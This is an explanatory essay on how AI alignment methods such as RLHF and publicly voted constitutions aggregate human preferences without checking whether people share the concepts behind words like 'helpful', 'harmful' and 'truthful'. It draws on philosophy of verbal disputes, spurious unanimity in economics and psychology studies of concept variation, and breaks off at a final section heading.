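# Identifying shared concepts across people when aggregating human preferences for AI

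## What preference aggregation assumes about meaning

Preference aggregation uses a rule to turn many people's preferences into one ranking, score or decision, as an election does. AI developers use it to decide how a chatbot should behave towards people who want different things from it, mainly in two ways. They ask people which of two chatbot answers is better and train a scoring model on their choices, or they put written principles to a vote and train the chatbot to follow the ones that win. Both methods aggregate only the choices people make, so the result doesn't show whether two people who made the same choice meant the same thing by it.

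A concept is the mental category a person uses to sort cases and draw inferences, as distinct from the word that expresses it. Its extension is the set of cases it applies to, so the extension of someone's concept of rudeness includes every remark that person considers rude. An ontology is the full set of concepts that a person or an AI system uses to describe the world. A concept mapping is an explicit correspondence between one person's concepts and another's. It can be partial, because some concepts have no counterpart. It can also be many-to-one, as when one person separates lying from misleading and another treats both as dishonesty.

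### Comparisons pooled into a score

The comparison method goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators (people paid, or AI models prompted, to judge AI outputs) read a prompt and two responses to it and pick the better one. Developers use the picks to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then adjust the chatbot so that it produces responses with high scores. The usual bridge from picks to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, state in this form:

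$$P_x(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $y$ and $y'$ are two responses to it. The left-hand side is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. The function $r$ scores each response, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With unlimited data and unrestricted scores, the result ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their average success against the others.

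The score $r(x,y)$ does not depend on who is judging, so the same scale applies to everyone. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators take "better" to mean more informative and pick response A, while 40 take it to mean kinder and pick response B. The best-fitting scores put A ahead by ln(60/40), about 0.41. The gap would be the same if all 100 took "better" to mean more informative but found the choice close, and each picked A six times in ten. Halpern and colleagues similarly describe the assumption that annotators are interchangeable and that their conflicts are noisy observations of one common truth.

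Training can also turn a small majority among annotators into a large difference in the chatbot's behaviour. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues give for the last stage of training, the chatbot's original probability of producing a response is multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high scores. If $\beta$ is 10 and the two responses started out equally likely, the 60–40 split among annotators makes the chatbot about 58 times as likely to produce A as the other response.

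For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpfulness" and "harmfulness" mean. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more closely checked dataset. The interface recorded how strongly a worker preferred one response, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. They later found that they agreed with the workers about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from carelessness, how much from different values and how much from different ideas of what help is.

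Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that pooling annotators' preferences is reasonable only if annotators share an understanding of what they are evaluating, their views are stable, and the interface captures those views without distortion. They accept that many RLHF tasks plausibly meet these conditions, especially those where one response is clearly better. Their example of a failure is the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental traits, call this a failure of measurement invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. Repeating the question does not reveal the problem, because an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently.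 To detect it, researchers need interviews or statistical tests of whether different groups respond differently to the same item.

The experiments by Ghafouri and colleagues measure how often annotators contradict themselves, so they do not establish how common differing interpretations are. In one case, however, an annotator twice scored the same neutral reply to a question about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, giving it 87 the first time and 54 the second. The researchers suspect that the reply looked balanced the first time and evasive the second. If so, the annotator was not applying the same standard both times.

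### Votes on written principles

Principles look like a cure, since they put the standard into words. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, developers write a list of principles called a constitution, and a model criticises and compares responses in the light of it. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, had the public supply the list. A sample of 1,002 American adults used a version of Polis, an online platform on which participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements survived moderation. The researchers then ranked each statement by its group-aware consensus:

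$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

In this formula, $s$ is a statement, $G$ is the set of opinion groups that the software finds by clustering people who vote alike (there were two), and $P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$ is the estimated probability that a random member of group $g$ agrees with the statement. Because the probabilities are multiplied, a statement scores low if one group mostly rejects it, even if everyone else agrees with it. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agree, the score is 0.72, just below the researchers' final cut-off of 0.723.

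In this calculation, each vote is tied to a statement's wording, so an "agree" counts the same however the voter interpreted the statement. The opinion groups are based on the same votes, so two people who want a chatbot to behave the same way can end up in different groups if they interpret the statements differently.

After the vote, three researchers again had to interpret what participants meant. They merged similar statements by hand so that no idea counted twice, combining one participant's request for "truthful" answers with another's for information given in an "honest" manner. Each merger is a small concept mapping, a judgement that people who wrote different words had the same idea. The researchers also rephrased the winning statements as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that both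 steps leave room for the researchers' discretion and threaten the validity of the result. The three worked independently and settled differences by consensus, which guards against one person's mistake but does little if all three misread the participants in the same way.

Vague wording can help a text win votes. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that when a statute can bear several meanings, each drafter can agree to it while keeping the meaning they prefer. Their differences become a problem when someone has to apply the text. The researchers took 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and asked five AI models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.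 For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the share was above 85 per cent. On the five most contested rules, disagreement generally fell when the researchers gave all the models the same principle of interpretation, which suggests that the models had been reading the rules differently. Because the study tested models, its figures don't estimate how much people differ, but they are relevant to training, where a model applies the constitution.

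OpenAI met the same difficulty when it combined the two forms. In its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked four responses to each prompt, and a model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. But OpenAI noted that a sentence in the Spec about fulfilling requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum" could be interpreted in many ways and so produce different rankings. It also did not check its final proposals for changing the Spec with the people whose rankings had prompted them. Misreadings matter a great deal in such exercises because, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes of the public constitution, the principles that most participants choose also govern the model when dissenters use it.

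### Word, concept, belief and value

When two people disagree about a response or a principle, they may differ in the word they use, the concept behind it, their beliefs about the facts, or their values. Suppose Ana and Ben compare two replies to a healthy adult who wants to fast for five days. One reply gives a plan and the other declines. At first, Ana and Ben both use "harmful" to mean likely to injure someone's body, believe that a five-day fast is likely to do that, and rank avoiding harm above giving users what they ask for, so both pick the refusal.

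Ben could differ from Ana in just one of four ways. If only his word differs, he says "unsafe" where Ana says "harmful", and he still picks the refusal. Any of the other three differences leads him to pick the plan. If only his concept differs, he shares Ana's medical opinion and gives avoiding harm the same priority, but he uses "harmful" only for injuries that people have not chosen to risk, which excludes the fast. If only his belief differs, he thinks that healthy adults come through such a fast unhurt. If only his values differ, he agrees that the plan is harmful in Ana's sense but puts the user's wishes first.

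A dataset of comparisons thus records the same pick for the plan whether it reflects a different concept, a different belief or a different value. These differences call for different remedies. Medical evidence could end a dispute about what fasting does. A dispute that comes from two senses of "harmful" calls for a better question, and an aggregation rule is meant to settle disputes about how much the user's wishes should count. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly write that real differences in values may justify tailoring a model to each user, whereas differences in interpretation are a reason to repair the survey.

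The distinction between concepts and values is the hardest to maintain. Ben may well have a narrow concept of harm because consent is important to him. The example holds his values fixed only in the sense that he and Ana give the same priority to whatever each of them considers "harmful", even though those things differ.

### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Philosophers call a concept thick when it both describes and evaluates, as "harmful", "healthy" and "honest" do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) bases much of its criticism of current practice on the contrast between thick concepts and the thin notion of a preference. It calls the dominant approach preferentist and divides it into four theses: that human behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of preferences, that rationality means maximising expected utility, that aligning an AI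 system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their aggregate preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a preference only ranks one option above another and omits the reason. To judge whether an action is helpful, someone has to estimate the goal of the person being helped and then ask whether the action served it. A score for "better" includes neither step. They would rather model a decision in stages, in which people evaluate the options under each of their concepts, weigh those evaluations against one another where they can, and only then decide. In that model, Ben's narrow concept of harm belongs to the evaluation stage and his regard for the user's wishes belongs to the weighing stage, whereas a single reward score does not separate them.

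Aggregation does have a theoretical defence, in a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If every person and the AI system obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and if the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does, then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

Each $U_i$ is one person's utility function, and each $w_i$ is a fixed weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention in a footnote that the theorem also requires everyone to have the same beliefs. Because the same outcome $x$ appears in every person's function, all $n$ people must also be able to use the same description of the outcomes. Ana and Ben can differ in four ways, but the theorem allows them to differ only in their values.

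Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with standards suited to its role, which the people affected negotiate, rather than with aggregate preferences. They expect people to agree on norms far more easily than on a single scale for ranking all outcomes. They may be right, but the lawyers' point about vague statutes applies here too, since some of that ease may come from each party reading the norm in its own way. Replacing preferences with norms therefore changes where people need shared meanings but doesn't ensure that they have them.

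The alignment literature offers little help in defining "values", its central term. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 frequently cited alignment papers from 2016 to 2024. They found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described "values", and 82 per cent used preferences as a proxy for them. The 79 per cent figure is rough, because the reviewers agreed on whether a paper defined value only 75 per cent of the time, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.22.

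### Value extrapolation

Some proposals go beyond people's current preferences and use value extrapolation, which means working out what a person would value with more knowledge and reflection, or how one of their values applies to situations unlike those in which they learned it. In a modest version, an AI system serves the preferences someone would have if better informed. The most ambitious version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is based on what humanity as a whole would endorse on reflection. Value extrapolation needs concept mapping as much as voting does. Ana's and Ben's concepts of harm might agree on every case either of them has met but differ on a new one, such as a chatbot companion that a lonely user cannot bear to give up, so their past choices would not settle how to extend either concept. Learning can also change the concepts themselves. If Ana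 comes to classify injuries differently, someone has to decide which of her later concepts corresponds to the "harm" she cares about now, and then how that concept corresponds to Ben's.

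## False agreement and false disagreement

People can use the same word for different concepts, or different words for the same concept. A survey that compares only their words produces false agreement when people endorse the same words but would choose differently in concrete cases, and false disagreement when they endorse different words but would choose alike. For example, Ana and Ben would be in false agreement if both voted for "The assistant should avoid harm" and then picked different replies about fasting, because Ben's concept of harm excludes risks that people choose to run.

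### An invented vote on "truthful"

Suppose that 100 people vote on the statement "The assistant should be truthful", with the results below. Real survey data on "truthfulness" exist, but invented round numbers keep the arithmetic simple.

| Voters | Vote | What they take "truthful" to mean | What they want the assistant to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | For | Says what reliable sources support | Say what reliable sources support |
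| 30 | For | Presents all sides | Present all sides |
| 20 | For | Says unpopular things | Say unpopular things |
| 10 | Against | Is blunt | Say what reliable sources support |

The 10 opponents would have voted for "accurate", by which they mean what the first 40 mean by "truthful". People therefore split 90 to 10 on the word, but 50, 30 and 20 by concept. Saying that those 50 people share a concept means only that they would pick the same responses. It doesn't address what makes two concepts identical.

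Both errors are common in this vote. The 90 supporters form 4,005 pairs, and in 2,600 of those pairs (65 per cent) the two people mean different things. In another 900 pairs, the two people voted in opposite ways, but in 400 of those pairs they want the same behaviour.

Many questions would not reveal the differences. If a user asked for the capital of Australia, all 100 people would want the assistant to answer "Canberra". If the user asked whether the Moon landings were staged, 50 would want it to say that they were not, 30 would want it to set out the sceptics' case as well, and 20 would want it to challenge the accepted account. A developer who tested the principle only on questions like the first would find no problem with it.

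If the developer treats the 90 per cent as a mandate, the assistant still has to follow some interpretation of "truthful". The interpretation about reliable sources gives 50 people what they want, including 10 who voted against the statement. The one about unpopular things satisfies only 20, and none satisfies 90. Dividing people by concept doesn't settle which interpretation to follow either, because it counts only first preferences. For example, people who want all sides presented may be nearly as happy with well-sourced answers.

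False disagreement can also change a result. The group-aware score that Huang and colleagues used multiplies the groups' agreement rates. If the software put the 10 opponents in a group of their own, the score for "truthful" would fall close to zero, and the statement would lose because of people who want the same thing as the largest group. False disagreement is easier to notice than false agreement, though, because an objection gives someone a reason to ask what the objector means, while nobody has a reason to ask the 90 supporters what they mean.

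### Barring the disputed word

Philosophers have a test for whether a disagreement is only about words. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) starts from a story told by William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means to pass north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means to pass in front of it, to one side, behind it and to the other side. The people arguing agree about every movement and disagree only about the phrase.

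Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when the parties disagree about what some term means and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. A dispute can also be partly verbal. He also recognises merely verbal agreement, in which people accept the same sentence because they understand a key term differently. The 90 votes for "truthful" are an example.

Asking people for definitions is an unreliable way to detect such cases, since few people can define the words they use. Chalmers proposes a method of elimination instead:

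1. Bar the disputed word, and any words that both sides accept as its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary on which the parties still disagree. This disagreement must not itself be verbal, and it must be part of the original one. It is part of the original if settling it either way would lead reasonable parties to agree on the original question too. It doesn't count if it would do so only by settling how to use the barred word.
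3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about the new sentence instead. If there is none, the dispute was wholly verbal, with one exception for very basic words.

Suppose an AI assistant refuses to write a satirical poem about a serving president. Cara calls the refusal censorship, and Dev says it isn't. Someone then asks them to say what they disagree about without using the word "censorship".

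In one version of the quarrel, Cara and Dev's disagreement is false because they differ only in how they use the word "censorship". Cara applies it to any suppression of lawful expression, and Dev applies it only to suppression by a state. Both believe that the company made the rule without government pressure, that the poem would have been lawful, and that the assistant should have written it. They would vote differently on the statement "The refusal was censorship", but as annotators they would both pick the poem over the refusal.

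In another version, Cara and Dev both use "censorship" for wrongful suppression by anyone, but they disagree about whether the refusal was wrong. Dev thinks a private company may turn down any request, while Cara thinks a company with hundreds of millions of users owes them lawful satire. They would still have this dispute about values if they stopped using the word. They could also disagree about the facts. If both use the word only for suppression by a state, they may still disagree about whether an official pressured the company, a question that documents might settle.

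The parties can repeat the procedure if the new sentence contains another suspect word, such as "lawful". Chalmers also describes a variant that replaces the disputed word with numbered terms, one for each definition. The 100 voters could vote separately on truthful₁ (says what reliable sources support), truthful₂ (presents all sides) and truthful₃ (says unpopular things). If each voter backed one, the totals would be 50, 30 and 20. Elimination can also expose false agreement if someone thinks to apply it, because it can clarify a claim that nobody disputes.

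Chalmers calls the exception in the third step vocabulary exhaustion. If a language had only one moral term, "good", barring it could leave people unable to state a real moral dispute. He thinks such cases are rare in English and arise only for terms that express especially basic concepts. A dispute about what an assistant "should" do may be such a case. He presents the method as an aid to judgement, not a mechanical procedure, because the second step already requires someone to recognise whether the remaining disagreement is verbal.

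According to *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal bears a heavy burden of proof, since philosophers usually state their views with care. The burden should be lighter for disagreements in a public vote, where participants respond to short statements written by strangers and usually cannot ask what the words mean.

### Agreement for opposed reasons

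Economists have studied a problem similar to false agreement. Under the Pareto principle, society should prefer one option to another whenever everyone does. Philippe Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that this unanimity should not count when people have conflicting reasons for their preference.

Mongin imagines a poor, traditional country whose people all want a bridge to a richer and more modern neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end the old way of life, and they welcome that. The others expect it to bring a little convenience and leave the old way of life intact, which is what they want. An international organisation is willing to pay for the bridge if everyone agrees. Mongin thinks the organisation should not base its case for funding on this unanimity.

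The algebra shows how two opposed differences can cancel out. Suppose that policy $a$ leads to outcome $c$ if event $E$ happens and to outcome $c'$ if it doesn't, while policy $b$ does the reverse. A person $i$ who assigns probability $P_i$ to events and utility $U_i$ to outcomes prefers $a$ to $b$ exactly when

$$\big[P_i(E)-P_i(\text{not }E)\big]\,\big[U_i(c)-U_i(c')\big]>0$$

If one person thinks $E$ is likely and prefers $c$, both factors are positive. If another thinks $E$ is unlikely and prefers $c'$, both are negative. The product is positive in both cases, so both people choose $a$ even though they disagree about the facts and about what is desirable.

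*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5. A man who thinks he will win with probability $p$ expects $p-5(1-p)$ from the duel, which is positive only if $p$ is above 5/6, or about 83 per cent. Each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win, so both want to fight. They cannot both be right, since their chances of winning cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. If they shared one estimate, at least one of them would not want to fight.

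Mongin reasons that an outside observer who follows the Pareto principle may draw only on people's preferences and their reasons for them. A bare preference is not a reason, and here the reasons conflict, so the observer has no basis for a verdict and need not oppose the bridge. Gilboa and colleagues similarly claim only that society cannot justify the duel by the gentlemen's agreement, not that the duel should not take place.

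As a remedy, they apply the Pareto principle only to options for which everyone assigns the same probabilities to the relevant events. If all members of society and society itself maximise expected utility, society's beliefs must then be a weighted sum of individual beliefs, and its utilities a weighted sum of individual utilities. In the duel, if both men get equal weight and each is exactly 85 per cent sure he will win, society gives each a 50 per cent chance of winning. It values either man's death at −2, the average of 1 and −5, so it prefers no duel.

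Applied to words, the same idea would mean counting unanimous support for a principle only where the voters would apply it to the same cases. That would rule out false agreement, but it would not make every remaining agreement trustworthy. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. Each draws a white ball, assumes the other drew a black one, and concludes that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. An observer who knows the set-up and hears both answers can infer that both drew white, so the total is even. The two people understood the question the same way and reasoned the same way, but their shared answer was wrong. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a similar objection to the restricted Pareto principle, which can bind society to a unanimous preference that everyone would give up after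 pooling what they know.

### How far a difference of meaning resembles a difference of belief

Voting for a principle is like betting on how the developer will interpret it. Suppose that each supporter of "truthful" values the behaviour they have in mind at 1, having no rule at 0, and either of the other two behaviours at −1. If a supporter thinks the developer shares their interpretation with probability $p$, the rule is worth $p-(1-p)$ to them, so they should vote for it only if $p$ is above one half. All three groups voted for it, each assuming that the developer shared its interpretation. As in the duel, they cannot all be right, because the probabilities of the three interpretations add up to 1 and so cannot all exceed one half.

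False agreement is a form of spurious unanimity to the extent that each group wants something different and expects the same rule to deliver it. Chalmers's account supports the comparison, since he traces verbal disputes to differing beliefs, often tacit, about what a term means.

The comparison has limits, however. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, distinguish tastes, which cannot be wrong, from beliefs, which can. When two people trade because of incompatible beliefs, at least one of them may be mistaken. A voter's forecast of how a developer will apply "truthful" can be mistaken in the same way. But the voter's own concept of "truthful" is closer to a taste, because nothing about the world makes it an error to classify answers by whether they present all sides. The voter can still be wrong about how other people use the word.

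Differences of belief and differences of meaning also need different remedies. Evidence to settle a difference of belief may be expensive or unavailable, but a developer can remove a difference over the meaning of "truthful" in a rule by printing a definition beside it. Averaging also works for beliefs but not for meanings. The average of 85 and 15 per cent is another probability, but there is no obvious midpoint between saying what reliable sources support and presenting all sides. An assistant that did each half the time would be choosing between two concepts at random.

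### Vague principles and annotators' labels

In AI training, the people who interpret a principle are often annotators. Behrooz Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws on hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, to argue that even a clearly stated principle may not determine a judgement. Someone has to decide which features of the case matter, how broadly to read the principle, and how much weight to give it against others. A label that marks one response as better records none of these decisions. Razeghi concludes that a dataset can look as if it follows a set of principles even though some of the judgements behind its labels came from outside those principles and nobody can recover them from the labels.

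Razeghi's argument is conceptual, and its main evidence comes from *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* by Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025). They applied 21 principles from Huang and colleagues' public-input project to two collections of human comparisons, Anthropic's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF. For each pair of responses, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which one better followed each principle, or that neither did. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. In the rest, either every principle that favoured a response favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either.

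When the principles agreed on a pair, the human label went against them 28.9 per cent of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4 per cent of the time in the PKU data. The study compared human labels with GPT-4o's interpretation of the principles, and did not compare annotators with one another. Anthropic's annotators had also worked largely from their own intuitions about harm, not from this list of principles, so they had no such text to misread. The results therefore don't quite fit Buyl and colleagues' description of them as arbitrary discretion, or Razeghi's reading of them as disagreement between annotators or a failure to heed the text of the principles. Some of the 28.9 per cent may be carelessness, but some may come from people whose concepts of cruelty or racism differ from the model's. GPT-4o's own choices went against the principles in under 1 per cent of pairs, as one would expect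 when the same model both makes the choices and interprets the principles.

The pairs on which principles conflicted are no easier to interpret. Annotators of Anthropic's data tended to favor rejecting cruelty and to disfavor protecting free speech, though they did not favor any principle every time. They may care more about cruelty, or they may count more things as cruel, and one label per pair is not enough information to tell which.

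Razeghi adds a reason why checking existing labels can miss the problem. Most audits use fixed pairs of responses, whereas a deployed chatbot writes its own and may ask a question, hedge or refuse. The more the chatbot's responses differ from those in the audit, the more the failure rates can differ. Suppose the three interpretations of "truthful" lead to different choices on 1 in 50 of the pairs in a dataset, but on 1 in 5 of the political questions users ask. An audit of the dataset would underestimate the rate of false agreement in those conversations by a factor of ten.

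### Disputes over what a word should mean

Some philosophers object that removing a disputed word can remove what the dispute was about. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013) argue that two people can mean different things by a word such as "good" and still really disagree, because they can disagree about which concept the word should express. This challenges a common argument that people who really disagree using such a word must mean the same thing by it. Plunkett and Sundell call this kind of exchange a metalinguistic negotiation. For example, people may agree on every fact about the racehorse Secretariat and still argue over whether he was an athlete, because they disagree about who deserves the honours that go with the word. Plunkett and Sundell add that the speakers may not realise they are arguing about which concept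 to use.

Cara may be doing this with "censorship". People condemn what they call censorship, so if the word covers refusals by companies, companies will have to answer for them. If so, Chalmers's test is misleading in the first version of the quarrel, because Cara and Dev agree about the poem but still disagree about how seriously the public should take such refusals.

Chalmers accepts part of the point. He says that words matter in laws and contracts, and that whether an act counts as "torture" can gravely affect attitudes towards it. Such disputes are verbal but not merely verbal. The parties can also state what depends on the label without using it. Cara can say that the public should condemn companies for such refusals as strongly as it condemns governments, and Dev can deny it. If they disagree about that, the test has revealed a dispute about values.

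In *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, Erich Rast agrees that some disputes about values are metalinguistic, meaning that they are about how a word should be used. But he thinks Plunkett and Sundell get the order of justification backwards when they say that speakers negotiate the best use of a term on the basis of its existing social role. If people's values instead justify how they want to use the term, asking about those values directly should lose less information. The wording still matters when the winning statement becomes a training instruction, because a model will apply the word itself to new cases. A consultation would therefore do better to ask both what the assistant should do and which word the rule should contain.

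Even this may not work for some words. In 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the term "essentially contested concepts" for concepts such as art, democracy and social justice, whose users permanently dispute their proper use. Each party knows that others use the word differently but maintains that its own use is the right one. This gives a practical way to tell such a dispute from a misunderstanding. If the 40 and the 30 learn how the other group uses "truthful" and are content with two labels, they had only misunderstood each other. If both insist on keeping the word, a printed definition will still tell annotators what to do, but the group whose meaning was rejected will see it as a defeat.

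### Agreements that leave details open

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends vagueness on different grounds. In the 1990s he wrote about what he calls incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on a result without agreeing on the theory behind it, or agree on a principle without agreeing on what it requires. For example, people who all support racial equality disagree about affirmative action. Such agreements let people with deep differences adopt a constitution and live under it. A group that had to settle the meaning of "truthful" before voting might never adopt any principle.

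Agreement on results is the easier kind to defend. If people would pick the same responses for different reasons, they are not in false agreement, at least until a case arises where their reasons lead to different choices. Mongin would disagree, because he extends his argument to cases without uncertainty. In a second version of the bridge story, everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants the first effect enough to put up with the second, and the other has the opposite priorities. Mongin still denies that their unanimity should influence an observer. His argument is weaker here than in the duel, because both groups will get exactly what they expect and prefer it to having no bridge.

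Agreement on an unspecified principle is riskier, because some supporters may not get what they expect. Much depends on whether they know the details are undecided. Suppose the developer tells the 90 supporters about the three interpretations and says each is equally likely to guide training. With the values used earlier, the rule is now worth 1/3 − 2/3, or −1/3, to each of them, and they should withdraw their support. If they mind the other two behaviours much less, at −0.2 instead of −1, the rule is worth 0.2 and they should keep supporting it. They would then really agree to accept any of the three, which is the kind of agreement Sunstein has in mind.

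It also matters who fills in the details. Courts do so case by case and publish their reasons, and other courts can correct them. Buyl and colleagues point out that a choice made in training can spread at once to millions of conversations. Razeghi proposes that systems or their trainers record why one principle prevailed over another, so outsiders can review the decision. Without such a record, people who voted for "truthful" expecting its meaning to be worked out later cannot learn which meaning they got, or contest it.

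## How far people's concepts differ

The vote on "truthful" used invented numbers, so it shows how false agreement works but not how common it is. Psychologists and linguists have measured differences in meaning by asking people to sort borderline cases, collecting similarity judgements, reading what people write in their own words, and comparing how languages use words that dictionaries treat as equivalent.

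### Borderline cases of common words

Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019), in *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, recruited 104 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site. On each of 200 trials, a participant read a short phrase, chose which of two opposite words applied to it, and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree. Half the participants judged ten political words, such as "justice", and the other half judged ten everyday words, such as "friend". Participants decided, for example, whether killing a murderer is justice or injustice, and whether a 17-year-old is an adult or a child. Another item was whether making true but misleading statements is honesty or dishonesty, which a chatbot's developer also has to decide before applying a rule about honesty.

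The researchers chose borderline cases to find roughly the greatest variation each word allows. Their results therefore show how far people's concepts differ in such cases, not how often people misunderstand each other in ordinary conversation.

A participant's answers to the ten sentences for a word give a rough picture of its extension for that person. Ten two-way choices allow 1,024 different patterns, so the researchers needed a rule for when two patterns differ enough to count as two concepts. They used a statistical model that sorts people into clusters. It prefers few clusters but adds one when people's answers differ too much for a single pattern to explain. The preference for few clusters comes from a formula called the Chinese restaurant process, which gives each possible sorting a probability before the model sees any answers:

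$$P(x_1,\dots,x_k)=\frac{\Gamma(\theta)\,\theta^{k}}{\Gamma(n+\theta)}\prod_{i=1}^{k}\Gamma(x_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of people, $k$ is the number of clusters, $x_i$ is the number of people in cluster $i$, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials. $\theta$ controls how readily new clusters form and is set to 1. The formula works as if people entered a restaurant one at a time, with each table representing a cluster. Each person either joins an occupied table, with probability proportional to the number already sitting there, or starts a new one. The 47th person starts a new table with probability 1/47.

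Martí and colleagues extrapolated from their sample to the whole population and estimated about five concepts per word, for both political and everyday words. The estimate rose to seven with a prior that treated all sortings as equally probable. Adding sentences hardly changed the estimate, and adding people raised it slowly.

The figure of five partly reflects the formula. Each half of the study had about 47 usable participants, and for that many people the expected number of clusters under the formula is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/47, or about 4.4, before any answers are considered. The other prior favours many more clusters but still gave only seven, so the answers did limit the estimate. The study is still better evidence that people draw the boundaries of common words differently than of how many ways they draw them.

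### Animals and politicians

*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a larger study from the same laboratory, had 1,799 participants. Each was given one animal or American politician, saw 36 pairs of others from the same list, and chose which of each pair was more similar to it. One question was whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. With about 90 people per word, the clustering model found 5 to 13 concepts for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The model's prior alone would produce about five on average, clearly fewer than the model found for politicians.

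To estimate how many concepts the sample had missed, the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. Its basic form is

$$\hat S = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

where $S_{\text{obs}}$ is the number of clusters found among $n$ people, $f_1$ is the number of clusters with one member, and $f_2$ is the number with two. If 90 people formed eight clusters, four with one member and two with two, the estimate would be 8 + 3.96, or about 12. The reasoning is that a sample with many species seen only once has probably missed others. A refined version gave between 5 and 50 concepts per word in the population. These totals are fragile because they depend on the smallest clusters, and one careless participant can look like a new species.

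The probability that two randomly chosen people belong to the same cluster is more robust because it depends mainly on the largest clusters. It ranged from 14 to 70 per cent for animals and from 13 to 33 per cent for politicians. So at least two-thirds of pairs would have measurably different concepts of each politician.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes or no to 105 features of two animals or two politicians, and the number of clusters was similar. Most participants agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Most agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but they disagreed about whether he is interesting.

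Some of these differences can exist even when people agree on which things a word refers to. Everyone in the study could presumably pick out the same Donald Trump and the same penguins, but people varied in how they compared and described them, and their beliefs and attitudes are part of that variation. The 2019 experiment is closer to the problem of applying a principle, because participants judged whether a word applied to a case.

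### Expecting others to agree

In both studies, people overestimated how many others would give the same answer. In the 2019 study, participants mostly guessed that a majority would agree with them, and the second most common guess was that all 100 people would. In the later study, participants predicted that about two-thirds would agree, almost regardless of whether the true share was near zero or 80 per cent. Their predictions rose only for the most popular answers.

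Two-thirds is what someone would estimate if they knew only their own answer. If every split between two options is equally likely beforehand, seeing one person choose an option raises its expected share from one half to two-thirds. The figure may therefore reflect ignorance of other people's concepts more than a belief that everyone thinks alike, although ignorance doesn't explain why some participants expected all 100 to agree.

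Either way, the estimate is above the one-half threshold from the betting version of the vote on "truthful", so it is high enough to produce false agreement. A voter who expects two-thirds of people to share their interpretation of the word, and who sees the developer as a typical person, will vote for the rule whether 50 people share that interpretation or only 20.

### What people want when they ask for truth

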